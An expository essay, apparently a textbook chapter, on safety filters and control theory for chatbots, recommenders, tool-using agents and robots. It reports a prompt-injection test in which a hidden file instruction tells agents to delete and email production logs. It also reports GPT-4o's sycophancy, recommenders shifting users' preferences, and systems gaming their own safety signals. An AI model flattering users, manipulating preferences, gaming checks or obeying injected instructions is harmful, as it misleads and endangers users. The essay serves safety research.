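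The time a person has to respond seems to matter more than her ability. In Tempe, 1.2 s passed between the software's recognition of the emergency and the impact. A design that depends on a takeover within that time fails for most people, and neither better training nor a better alarm is likely to change that, so the machine needs its own fallback, even a crude one like braking in a straight line. The X-15's ground controllers, by contrast, had almost three minutes between the first erratic data and the spin. They had enough evidence and time to act, so a clear rule for aborting the flight might well have saved Adams.

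People are therefore better placed to decide whether a system should be operating at all, or how it should handle a situation once it has stopped safely. Remote staff who advise driverless taxis already do some of this work. They will face Bainbridge's problem too, because as the cars improve, the staff will get less practice and the cases that reach them will be stranger.

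## Conversation and recommendation, where harm is hard to observe

Someone who supervises a chatbot can read every word of a conversation without learning whether it is harming the user, whereas the operator in Tempe could have seen the danger by looking up. A car's sensors register a collision within a fraction of a second, but a user who follows bad investment advice may not lose her savings until a year later, and one who comes to believe something false may never find out. The state and constraint assumptions are therefore much harder to defend here than in driving.

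How hard it is to observe harm depends on what the system must protect. A shopping agent can read a user's bank balance, but the balance doesn't show whether the rent is due. Damage to health may appear long after the advice that caused it. No sensor measures beliefs or preferences, so the system has to infer them from messages, clicks and purchases. Its own earlier outputs have influenced all of this evidence.

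Bajcsy and Fisac separate a person's values from her needs. Values, such as a taste for short answers, belong in the objective, where the system can trade one against another. Needs, such as not being electrocuted, belong in the constraints, which must hold at all times.

### Three states, two of them hidden

The formalism in Bajcsy and Fisac's paper has a state for the world, $s$, one for the human, $z^{H}$, and one for the AI, $z^{AI}$. The world state might include a bank balance or the contents of a kitchen. The human's state consists of her beliefs and intentions. The AI's state is its internal representation of the situation, such as a language model's encoding of the conversation so far. They evolve as

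$$s_{t+1} = f^{s}(s_t, a^{AI}_t, a^{H}_t), \quad z^{H}_{t+1} = f^{H}(z^{H}_t, a^{AI}_t, a^{H}_t, o^{H}_t), \quad z^{AI}_{t+1} = f^{AI}(z^{AI}_t, a^{AI}_t, a^{H}_t, o^{AI}_t),$$

where $a$ stands for actions and $o$ for observations of the world. The AI has direct access only to its own state.

The true failure set $\mathcal{F}^{*}$ contains the pairs $(s, z^{H})$ in which a critical need goes unmet. The inferred failure set $\mathcal{F}^{AI}$ contains values of the AI's internal state $z^{AI}$. Because the two sets lie in different spaces, a designer can't compare them directly to find where they disagree. She would need to know which real situations each internal state might represent.

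Everything that follows happens in the AI's own state, written $z$ from here on. Let $g(z)$ be the safety margin, which is negative inside the inferred failure set, and let $\mathcal{A}(z)$ be the behaviour bound in that state. The worst-case margin satisfies

$$R(z) = \max_{a^{AI}} \; \min_{a^{H} \in \mathcal{A}(z)} \; \min\Big\{\, g(z),\; \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[R\big(f^{AI}(z, a^{AI}, a^{H}, o)\big)\big] \Big\}.$$

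This is the reachability equation for the pedestrian at the kerb, except that it includes the expectation $\mathbb{E}_o$ and uses an encoding of a conversation instead of positions and speeds.

The filter relies on a fallback policy $\pi_0$, as in model predictive shielding. The filter's safety monitor $\Delta(z, a)$ returns a non-negative number if $\pi_0$ could still keep the system safe after action $a$. An intervention rule replaces any proposed action that fails this check.

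### A bowl in the microwave

A child whose parents are out asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. The chatbot tells her to microwave the kernels in a bowl covered with a plate. A filter for dangerous text would not flag this answer, even though the child may use a metal bowl.

After a chatbot tells a user to start the microwave, she may put the phone down and miss any later warning. This is like a car getting too close to a crossing to stop in time. Bajcsy and Fisac's filter would therefore act earlier, changing "a bowl" to "a microwave-safe bowl" in the chatbot's instructions.

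The new wording is safe only if the behaviour bound excludes a child who uses a metal bowl anyway. If the bound included her, no wording would be safe and the chatbot would have to refuse. Bajcsy and Fisac let the designer exclude people who knowingly do the harmful thing, but the system has to infer what a person knows. A child who doesn't understand "microwave-safe" has done nothing reckless. If the system assumes she understood, her action falls outside the bound and the theorem doesn't cover it.

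Bajcsy and Fisac showed GPT-4 a similar conversation and asked whether the user might have come to harm. Its answer mentioned that the bowl might be unsuitable and that steam could build up under the plate. They offer this as anecdotal evidence that a model can supply common-sense constraints. But their question directed the model to look for harm in a finished conversation, whereas a filter has to detect the hazard before the message is sent, in the middle of a task that seems harmless.

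### What the theorem protects

Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem starts from an initial state that the monitor accepts under the fallback policy, $\Delta(z_0, \pi_0(z_0)) \ge 0$. For any task policy, and for any human behaviour with $a^{H}_t \in \mathcal{A}(z_t)$, the filtered interaction then satisfies

$$z_t \notin \mathcal{F}^{AI} \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0.$$

The paper gives no proof, but the induction used for the car also works here, as long as the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback policy will succeed.

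The conclusion says nothing about $\mathcal{F}^{*}$. To protect the person, the designer also needs

$$(s_t, z^{H}_t) \in \mathcal{F}^{*} \;\Rightarrow\; z_t \in \mathcal{F}^{AI},$$

which means that the system recognises every real failure as a possible failure. This is the state and constraint assumptions combined, and the theorem gives no help in establishing it.

Suppose that 100 million people each have one conversation a week, that one conversation in 1,000 ends in harm, and that the system recognises 80% of those cases. Each week, 20,000 people come to harm while the system stays outside its inferred failure set, as the theorem guarantees. If the system also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations, it raises about 1.08 million alarms a week, only 7% of them correct. A more sensitive threshold would miss fewer cases of harm but interrupt more harmless conversations.

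A system can also satisfy the constraint by changing the signal it relies on. If a chatbot infers distress from what a user writes, it can leave the inferred failure set by getting her to write about something else, even if she is still distressed.

Researchers have built filters of this kind for robots, where the labels are more trustworthy. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the usual construction, in which the margin is a classifier trained on observations that people have labelled as failures, and reinforcement learning computes the worst-case margin inside a learned world model. One such filter, described in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), keeps a robot arm from spilling the contents of a container. Anyone can check those labels by looking at the table, whereas someone labelling a chat transcript has to guess from the text what happened to the user.

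*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies control barrier functions to a language model's hidden state, the numbers the network computes to produce each token. Learned classifiers mark the boundary of the safe region, and the method corrects the hidden state at every token to keep it inside. The correction takes little compute because it has an explicit formula. The method enforces the learned boundary even if the classifiers have put it in the wrong place.

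### An average over observations

The theorem's guarantee of safety at all times is inconsistent with the equation for $R$, which averages over what the AI observes next.

Consider an assistant that manages a user's savings. The margin $g$ is the amount she has beyond what she needs to live on, currently $1,000. The fallback policy leaves the money alone, so $R = 1$ in thousands of dollars. The task policy proposes a bet that pays for a small treat 90% of the time and leaves her margin at 1. The other 10% of the time she loses $6,000, which takes the margin to −5. The average is

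$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 0.4.$$

This is positive, so a monitor based on the equation accepts the bet. It also accepts the next one, because a user who won is back where she started. After ten bets, the chance that she has fallen below what she needs is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. The filter does not intervene before the loss.

A designer can fix this by replacing the average with the worst possible observation. The monitor then values the bet at −5 and blocks it. But it would also block any investment that could conceivably lose too much, which brings back the overcaution that Bajcsy and Fisac want to avoid. They acknowledge that systems built from learned components will probably get only statistical assurances in the foreseeable future, and that these do not rule out rare disasters.

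*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) makes a weaker claim, which its mathematics supports. Its filter removes any next token that would lower the expected safety of the finished text below a floor, and the paper proves that expected safety then stays above the floor at every point in generation. If harmless text scores 1 and harmful text scores 0, a floor of 0.95 still allows a 5% chance, partway through generation, that the finished text will be harmful.

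#### Averaging probabilities instead

The other fix is to make the function measure the probability of harm. An average of probabilities is also a probability, so a large gain in one case can't cancel out a disaster in another. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) does this for language models that act by calling tools such as "read file" or "delete".

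Their state is a short list of yes-or-no facts, for example whether the agent is in a protected directory and whether it has permission to write there. Logs of past runs show how often each action led from one state to another. Since the logs are finite, the method keeps a set $C_{s,a}$ of transition probabilities that the data can't rule out. If $H_k(s)$ is the bound on the probability of harm within $k$ steps, then

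$$H_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \; \max_{q \in C_{s,a}} \; \sum_{s'} q(s')\, H_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $D(s)$ is the list of actions that the filter permits. The bound assumes that the agent always chooses the most dangerous permitted action, so it stays valid when someone replaces the language model with another. An action that never appears in the logs counts as maximally uncertain, and the filter blocks it if it could lead to harm.

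Baheri and Wei tested the filter in a simulated file system with seven controllers, six of them language-model configurations. In about a quarter of the episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them to an outsider. Without the filter, the controllers caused harm in 0% to 84.7% of episodes. No controller caused harm in 1,050 episodes with the filter. The attack had succeeded against the largest model in 31 of 39 attempts, and the filter stopped all of them without lowering the model's success at the task.

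The result depends on the list of facts. When Baheri and Wei deleted the fact recording whether the user has confirmed a change, a statistical test on the logs detected the omission. They stress that such a test can show that a list is inadequate but never that it is complete.

Little of this carries over to conversation. Software can check whether a file was deleted, but not whether a user was humiliated or came to hold a false belief. The method also assumes that the agent can halt safely at any time and that the environment responds the same way to every agent. People respond differently to different chatbots, and a chatbot that suddenly goes silent may hurt a user who is in distress.

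### Guardrails that recover

Most guardrails for language models only detect and refuse. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out that refusal can be dangerous. If an agent is driving a car toward an obstacle and stops steering, it causes a crash. With their guardrail, ReGuard, they try to build the filter that Bajcsy and Fisac described, including a fallback policy.

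ReGuard is a small language model with about one billion parameters. A language model normally assigns each possible next token a score for how likely it is. Pandya and colleagues retrain the model so that the score predicts the smallest safety margin the system will reach if it chooses that token and then acts as safely as it can. In training, the model acts in a simulator, which reports the real margin after each action. The target for each score is

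$$Q(z, a) = (1 - \gamma)\, g(s') + \gamma \min\Big\{ g(s'),\; \max_{a'} Q(z', a') \Big\},$$

where $s'$ and $z'$ are the next states. With $\gamma = 1$ this would be the reachability equation. The researchers use $\gamma = 0.99$ because standard learning algorithms need the discount to converge. Afterwards, the sign of the score serves as the monitor, and the token with the highest score as the fallback action. Because ReGuard checks only actions, it can protect agents that it was not trained with.

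#### Steering by text

In the main test, an agent steers a simulated car round two obstacles. It reads a written description of the scene and chooses left, right or straight on. Each model in this comparison steered the car for the whole run:

| Controller | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference filter with the car's exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Same small model, trained on another model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
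| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came close to the reference filter, which shows that a model can learn a reachability calculation from text. The comparison with the large models is less informative, because nobody had trained them for the task and newer models may do better.

ReGuard's monitor recognised only 56% of the proposed actions after which ReGuard's fallback policy would fail. The theorem requires the monitor to predict correctly how well the fallback can recover, but the monitor overestimates this. Pandya and colleagues say that they offer no formal guarantee.

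They also compared ReGuard with a version of Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, which they retrained to predict whether the next step would cause a crash. The retrained classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, which isn't possible in a moving car. It did not help agents reach the goal. Adding a recovery policy barely changed that, because a monitor that looks one step ahead warns too late for the car to turn.

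#### A shopping budget and a persuasive passenger

In the second test, an agent had to get an online shopping cart below $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded from seven of the eight starting carts (87.5%) and the untrained small model from five (62.5%). With so few carts, this difference could easily be chance. GPT-4o also succeeded from seven without special training.

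In the third test, the closest to conversation, ReGuard could only advise a driver, played by another language model. When it stepped in at dangerous moments, the share of failed runs fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who listened only to urgent-sounding advice, the share fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard's prompt included the correct manoeuvre, so it did not have to work out what to say from the scene alone.

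For the stubborn driver, ReGuard put the recommended action in capital letters and stressed the danger. This is reasonable when there is an obstacle ahead, but the training rewarded whatever wording persuaded the driver, so a guardrail with a badly chosen margin could learn to frighten people needlessly. Bajcsy and Fisac hope that safety filters will be hard to use for manipulation because they guard against every plausible behaviour without having to predict which is likely, but that hope doesn't apply to a filter that works by persuasion.

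The team that developed the method produced all of these results, using simulators that measure the margin exactly. Pandya and colleagues list the need for such simulators as a limitation, and it is the main obstacle to using the method for psychological harm, because a simulator would have to measure how a person feels weeks after a conversation. A second language model playing the user could generate replies, but any distress in them would be only another inference about how a person would feel.

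#### Asking the agent to try again

An easier way to recover is to tell the agent what was wrong and let it revise its plan. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) trains a guardrail to write such feedback and reports that this substantially reduces unsafe behaviour while agents still complete harmless tasks, though responses are slower.

Other tests are less encouraging. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small open models in simulated airline and retail customer service, with a verifier that checked each action against company policy. The verifier caught up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but after a blocked action the agents completed the task in at most 21% of cases, and almost never in the harder retail tasks. In most settings, the agents completed the task without a violation in fewer than 5% of all episodes. If the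 verifier rejected three attempts in a row, the system executed the last one anyway, so the verifier was not a safety filter in the control-theoretic sense.

*RAIL Guard* (2026) compared agents that had checks before each action with agents that could also repair their plans. Plan repair brought no statistically significant further gain in safety ($p = 0.614$). These studies suggest that, at least with weaker models, criticism is a poor replacement for a fallback policy that is trained for recovery and doesn't depend on the agent's ability to correct itself. ReGuard has such a policy, but the studies didn't test it.

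Making the guardrail too similar to the agent is also risky. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a planner and the model used to check it can share an error. If both learned from the same texts that flattery is harmless, the check will pass flattering advice every time.

### Recommenders as controllers of preference

A recommender system chooses what a person sees, measures what she clicks and uses those clicks to choose what to show next. In control terms, the items are the input and the clicks are the output. Her preferences belong in the state because they determine future clicks and because the items can change them. Performative prediction describes the same loop for a whole population, while this section considers what happens to one user.

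Suppose $x$ is the share of her reading time that a user wants to spend on posts that make her angry, and $u$ is the share of such posts in her feed. Left alone, she would settle at $x = 0.2$. Each week her taste moves a little towards what she sees and a little back towards that natural level:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + 0.2\,(u_k - x_k) + 0.1\,(0.2 - x_k).$$

If the feed simply matches her current taste, $u_k = x_k$, she stays at 0.2. But angry posts get more clicks, so the recommender shows more of them than she wants, $u_k = 0.5 + 0.5\,x_k$. Substituting this gives

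$$x_{k+1} = 0.8\,x_k + 0.12.$$

Her taste then goes from 0.2 to 0.28, 0.34 and 0.40, and settles at 0.6, where angry posts fill 80% of her feed. This equilibrium is asymptotically stable, because $(x - 0.6)^2$ is a Lyapunov function that falls by 36% every week. An engineer who checked only for stability would approve the system, and one who looked at the click data would see that her behaviour had become steady and predictable.

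A constraint could stop this. To keep $x$ at or below 0.3, the recommender must limit angry posts to 35% of the feed once she reaches 0.3. The calculation is as simple as for the car at the crossing, but the platform can't measure $x$. It records her clicks, which depend on what it showed her as well as on what she wanted.

#### Which preferences count

What the constraint should be is also unclear. At the start, the user would object to a life with three times as much anger in it, but at 0.6 she may say she likes her feed. Asking her afterwards doesn't settle whether the change was acceptable, because her answer would reflect preferences the system produced.

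In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained a model on past interactions to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They then penalised recommenders for moving preferences outside a region considered safe, such as one close to where preferences would have gone without a recommender's influence. In tests with simulated users, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged. These tests show that the method can find a preference shift when the assumed psychology is right, but they don't show how large such shifts are in real people.

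The natural course of a person's preferences is also a debatable standard. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommender has departed from that course and may be glad she did. A limit on all preference change would prevent that discovery as well as a shift toward anger.

#### Field experiments

Experiments on real platforms have produced mixed results on how much feeds change people. During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change significantly. In a study reported in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder feeds on X for ten days, raising or lowering users' exposure to hostile partisan content. Users' feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points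 on a 100-point scale.

The two results are compatible, because a chronological feed changes many things at once, while the second experiment changed only the hostile content. Neither experiment lasted long enough to rule out slow drift. In the example above, a user moves 8 percentage points in the first week but 40 in the long run, so a one-week trial would detect only a fifth of the effect.

There is better evidence that feeds can settle on content that users don't endorse. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed and asked users about individual posts. The ranking amplified angry posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. The controller was thus following users' clicks, which differed from their stated preferences.

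### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. According to the company's follow-up account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

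OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. For example, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 60% of users like it, while a flattering one scores 6 and 90% like it. If the share of likes has weight $w$, training favours flattery once $6 + 0.9w > 8 + 0.6w$, or $w > 6.7$, even if no rater wants a dishonest assistant.

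The checks before release did not stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the positive measurements. A larger trial would probably not have helped, because it would have measured more precisely how much users liked the model, which was one of the things training had increased.

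The safety argument's state assumption failed because nobody measured the quantity that the update harmed. Its constraint assumption also failed, because nothing in the release process ruled out a model for being too agreeable. The evidence comes from OpenAI itself, and the update combined several changes, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the problem. OpenAI said it would treat such behavioural problems as reasons to block future launches.

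Bajcsy and Fisac had warned of sycophancy a year earlier. They saw it as an early sign of what a system that plans further ahead might do over many conversations to win users' approval or serve someone else's interests.

### Who sets the limit

Bajcsy and Fisac list four ways to specify failure. Designers can write rules that apply to everyone, or a model can use common sense learned from text. An individual can state her own needs, such as a severe allergy, or the system can infer them from her behaviour, such as when a certain topic distresses her. Bajcsy and Fisac want a range of stakeholders to contribute, but don't settle which source should take priority when they disagree.

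Designers have to write the constraint in a form the software can check, so they always have some influence over it. They also have a conflict of interest, because a limit on angry posts or flattery may reduce engagement with the company's product. The GPT-4o episode suggests that carelessness can do the same damage as bad intent.

Users know their own needs best, and robotics is starting to develop ways for them to state limits. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a person describes the constraint in words, and a single filter makes a robot arm avoid the named object while still letting it touch others. ReGuard, by contrast, has one fixed specification. But a user's instructions protect her least when the system changes what she wants. Letting the system infer her needs doesn't solve this, and a system that can detect an undisclosed trauma to avoid it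 could also exploit it.

A user can partly protect herself by setting the limit in advance. The reader in the example could cap angry posts while her taste is still at 0.2, and have any increase in the cap take effect only after a month. This favours her earlier preferences over her later ones, which is defensible if she chose the arrangement herself. It does not protect the people her anger is directed at, who did not agree to the arrangement.

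Public bodies can represent those people and impose limits on companies that don't want them. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks they pose to users' mental well-being and to offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

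An inspector can check whether a reminder appeared after three hours, but not whether the child was better off for it. Legislators, like engineers, tend to write rules about things they can observe, so a legal constraint can match real harm as poorly as a technical one. Public rules are still the best source for a minimum level of protection that neither the company nor a user mid-conversation can switch off. There is a strong case for letting users tighten the limits beyond that minimum, because people differ in what hurts them and a single rule strict enough for everyone would make the system useless to most.

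## Keeping the assumptions true after deployment

A limit on flattery or on stopping distance protects people only while its assumptions hold, and these can fail after deployment. For example, brakes wear, a company replaces its perception network, or a delivery firm moves its robots from a campus to a city centre. The theorem behind the limit is still true, but it may no longer apply to the deployed system, so someone has to keep checking that its conditions are met.

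The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, shows what can happen when nobody rechecks a design's assumptions. The plant's designers relied on tests showing that its catalyst did not react with a liquid called ethylbenzene. The catalyst's composition later changed, but nobody repeated the tests. When operators warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene during a restart, the ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. A protection system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, stresses that the plant's physical safety devices worked as designed.

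Engineers look for such dangers through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could harm someone. They then present their conclusions in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The argument from five assumptions could serve as the outline of a safety case. "Safe enough" is weaker than "does no harm", because the National Academies define safety as keeping risk below the level that society accepts.

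A safety case can turn into a search for favourable evidence. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, the official review found that the safety work had focused on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for hazards.

Once the system is in use, runtime monitoring compares its behaviour with the assumptions in the safety case. For example, under the conformal bound on braking, the car overruns its predicted stopping point by more than 1.5 m on at most 5% of stops, so a company should expect about ten such overruns or fewer in 200 stops. If the bound still held and the stops were independent, the chance of 20 or more would be less than 1%, so a company that sees 20 should check the brakes, the roads and the model.

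This works because the car can measure where it stopped. But *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), notes that monitors often have no correct answer to check the system's output against. For example, if a camera misses a pedestrian, there may be no record that she was there.

### Safety as a control problem

Traditional safety engineering treats an accident as a chain of failures and tries to make each component more reliable. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks this misses accidents in which every component works as designed. She treats safety as a control problem, in which losses occur when controllers do not keep the system within its safety constraints. These controllers include software, operators, managers and regulators. Each acts on something below it, receives feedback and relies on a process model, which is its picture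 of the state of what it controls.

At Moerdijk, these outer loops were weak too. Operators without enough experience wrote the start-up instructions, and no safety expert reviewed them. Managers relied on the operators to notice anything strange, but did not give them the training or information to do so. Government inspectors mostly checked that the company had the right documents. The changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites, and Leveson asks whether the analysts at Moerdijk ever learned of them.

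Leveson proposes turning the assumptions in a hazard analysis into warning indicators. At Moerdijk, the indicator would have been a change in the catalyst. Leaks, which the industry commonly monitors, would not have revealed the danger. For an automated car, one useful indicator would be how close to the lane pedestrians wait. If the average falls from 1 second away to 0.8 seconds, the behaviour bound may be failing even if nobody has been hurt.

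### Analysing a delivery robot

Leveson's method of hazard analysis is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). As Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe it, analysts name the losses and hazards, draw the control loops, list the unsafe control actions and look for scenarios that could lead to each one. A control action can be unsafe because a controller:

- does not give it when it is needed;
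- gives it when it creates a hazard;
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) works backwards through a spacecraft crash in this way. The computer switched off the thrusters in mid-air because its process model showed the lander on the ground. The model was wrong because vibration from the unfolding legs had triggered the touchdown signal.

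Now consider a robot that delivers groceries along pavements and across roads, with a remote operator who helps when it gets stuck. The loss to prevent is an injury. The hazards are that the robot hits someone, that it stands in the road when traffic can move, and that it blocks a dropped kerb (the ramp between pavement and road) when someone needs it. A short analysis might produce this table:

| Control action | Unsafe if not given | Unsafe if given | Unsafe timing or duration | Missing feedback |
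|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software starts a crossing | Robot keeps waiting on a dropped kerb that someone needs | A car is turning into the road | Only three seconds of green remain | Time left on the signal; people approaching the kerb |
| Software stops the robot | A child steps in front | Robot is on a dropped kerb that someone needs | Robot stays after the child has gone | Location of dropped kerbs; people approaching from the road |
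| Operator restarts the robot | Robot remains in the road | A child is crouching by a wheel | Operator acts on video that is two seconds old | View of the ground by the wheels; age of the picture |
| Manager releases an update | A known fault stays in service | New braking software assumes an empty robot | Release comes before the winter tests | Near misses that pedestrians saw but could not report |

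The second row is the most instructive because stopping is the obvious fallback policy for a slow robot. Suppose someone walks in front of the robot and it stops on a dropped kerb. A wheelchair user crossing towards that kerb now can't leave the road before the lights change. The software treats a stationary robot as safe, and its map doesn't show dropped kerbs.

The analyst would add a constraint against blocking a dropped kerb and ask for the map data and sensors needed to enforce it. In the terms of a predictive safety filter, the terminal set included unsafe states. The theorem about the filter could not reveal this because the state did not include the kerb or the wheelchair user.

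### Is this control theory?

STPA and the mathematics of safe control both describe safety as enforcing constraints through feedback, and both consider the worst case. Control engineers also know the problem of a wrong process model, which they would call model error or a bad state estimate.

But STPA doesn't model the dynamics with equations, compute a safe set or prove a theorem. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete", but this applies only to the categories, and analysts may still fail to think of the wheelchair user. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for the scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

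*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on AI risk named after Leveson's book, quotes her observation that standards can take years to change and may lag behind technology. In the pilot model, a delay of $\tau$ limits the rate of correction to $\pi/(2\tau)$. By this formula, a regulator with a three-year delay could correct at a rate of at most about 0.52 per year before its corrections made matters worse. But this number means little, because nobody has shown that regulators respond in proportion to an error, as the formula requires. The comparison is still a useful warning that strong reactions to old information can overshoot.

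STPA therefore uses mostly the vocabulary of control theory, and its successes are not evidence for the theorems. It helps engineers identify the states, constraints and supervisors' duties that the theorems assume. Once the analyst has identified stopping at the dropped kerb as a hazard, a safety filter can keep the robot from stopping there.

The evidence that STPA finds more hazards than older methods is promising but thin. The handbook claims that it did so in every comparison. Leveson now writes that very few scientific comparisons exist and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses. She considers the best one a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant by Jamal and colleagues, including Thomas. An expert team had used HAZOP, a standard method that examines deviations from normal operation, and recommended 436 actions, but missed a valve requirement, which later contributed to a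 hydrogen fire. An STPA team that didn't know about the fire identified its causes with less than half the people and time.

This is good evidence that STPA can find something experts have missed. But the researchers examined an incident that HAZOP was already known to have missed, so STPA could not have done worse on it. A fair estimate of how often each method succeeds would require studying many plants, chosen before anyone knew what would go wrong.

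### Evidence that is still missing

The National Academies report considers how this kind of safety engineering could work with learned components. One problem is that roads, homes and hospitals are open worlds, where new objects or diseases appear even within the stated operating conditions. A system needs to detect such novelty and respond cautiously, for instance by slowing down near an object it cannot identify. Engineers can test a detector on kinds of objects they left out of training, but the result predicts future performance only if those objects resemble the ones that appear after deployment, which nobody can check in advance.

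*Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) shows why unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect, using the example of a network trained on six classes of images. When the network processed images from four other classes, its internal representations of some of them fell among those of the familiar classes, so a detector that relied on these representations could not flag them. A check that the system is within its operating conditions has a similar weakness. If a car uses a learned camera system to detect fog, an error in that system can let the car keep driving in fog that its guarantee doesn't cover.

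Learned perception also lacks requirements. An engineer can specify a stopping distance, but nobody knows how to write a formula for "this image contains a car". The training examples serve as the specification, and they can't cover every possible image. A system may also learn the wrong rule from them, as when one told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. The National Academies recommend specifying how much data each scenario needs and how varied it should be, and having a separate team collect the test data. They conclude that current learned components "fall short of safety-critical standards" because their training gives too little weight to rare events.

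*Science of Safe AI* adds the problem of certifying systems that change. It calls for new methods for aircraft that use camera images to guide the controls, and for statistical tools that allow medical systems to be retrained on new patient data without weakening the evaluation. Ordinary tests are not enough because testing many retrained models makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If a company tries 20 retrained models that are no better than the old one, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

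The participants had an interest in recommending more research, and their report argues for government funding, which is a reason to discount their priorities a little. That concern doesn't extend to the specific gaps they identify, because those follow from how engineers train and test these systems.

### Design as a continuing task

Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, concludes that design is never finished. Engineers protect a system against the hazards they know and cut cost and weight elsewhere, which can leave the system fragile when a new hazard appears. Budget and staff cuts also push organisations towards the limits of safe operation. He therefore wants companies to keep their simulators and design process ready for the next change. He takes this idea from David Woods, who describes a resilient system as "poised to adapt".

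A company also has to keep estimating the risk. Dietterich gives one death in 100 million hours as an example of an acceptable risk for a lorry on a freeway, which is far too rare to measure in ordinary tests. Engineers can instead simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i \text{ is harmful}]\, \frac{P(s_i)}{Q(s_i)}.$$

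$P(s)$ is the probability of situation $s$ in real operation, and $Q(s)$ is its probability in the simulation. If the simulation makes a situation 100 times as common, each case of harm in that situation counts as a hundredth of a case in the estimate of real-world harm. In one test of a runway detector, 57.2% of the samples chosen by a search for failures revealed failures, compared with 0.6% of random samples. But $P$ changes when a robot moves to a new city, or when people learn that it always yields, so the estimate goes out of date even if the software stays the same.

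Near misses can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, if the system recognises them. Suppose a car must keep 2 m away from pedestrians. It passes one at 2.3 m and records no violation, but only because she jumped out of the way. Dietterich proposes computing what would have happened if she had not. This calculation needs a model of her behaviour, which may be wrong. Even so, the calculation could reveal an incorrect bound on human behaviour that doesn't show up in crash records because people keep compensating for it.

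One redesign may not remove a problem. AdvSim, a method that changes the movements of other road users to provoke failures, increased collisions in simulated driving by 376%. Retraining on the difficult cases still left a collision rate of 17.7%. Every new version also needs new evidence. A company can retrain the task policy behind a verified safety filter without repeating the proof, but if it changes the perception network or the dynamics model, it must recheck the model assumption.

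### Rules for systems that change after approval

#### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews significant changes to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the new version. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can also authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the original device. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the procedure for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks.

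The maker of an insulin controller might plan to retrain it on new glucose data and release the update only if time below 70 mg/dL stays under a fixed limit in a separate test. The test mainly checks the model assumption. Fixing the limit in advance keeps the company from lowering its standard after a disappointing result. But the test data may come from people who announced their meals. If wearers stop announcing meals because the new version works well, the behaviour assumption can fail after the update has passed.

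#### Machinery in the European Union

Most of the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. It will require an independent body to assess systems that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how that behaviour is expected to evolve. The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, record data on its safety-related decisions, and allow people to correct it at all times.

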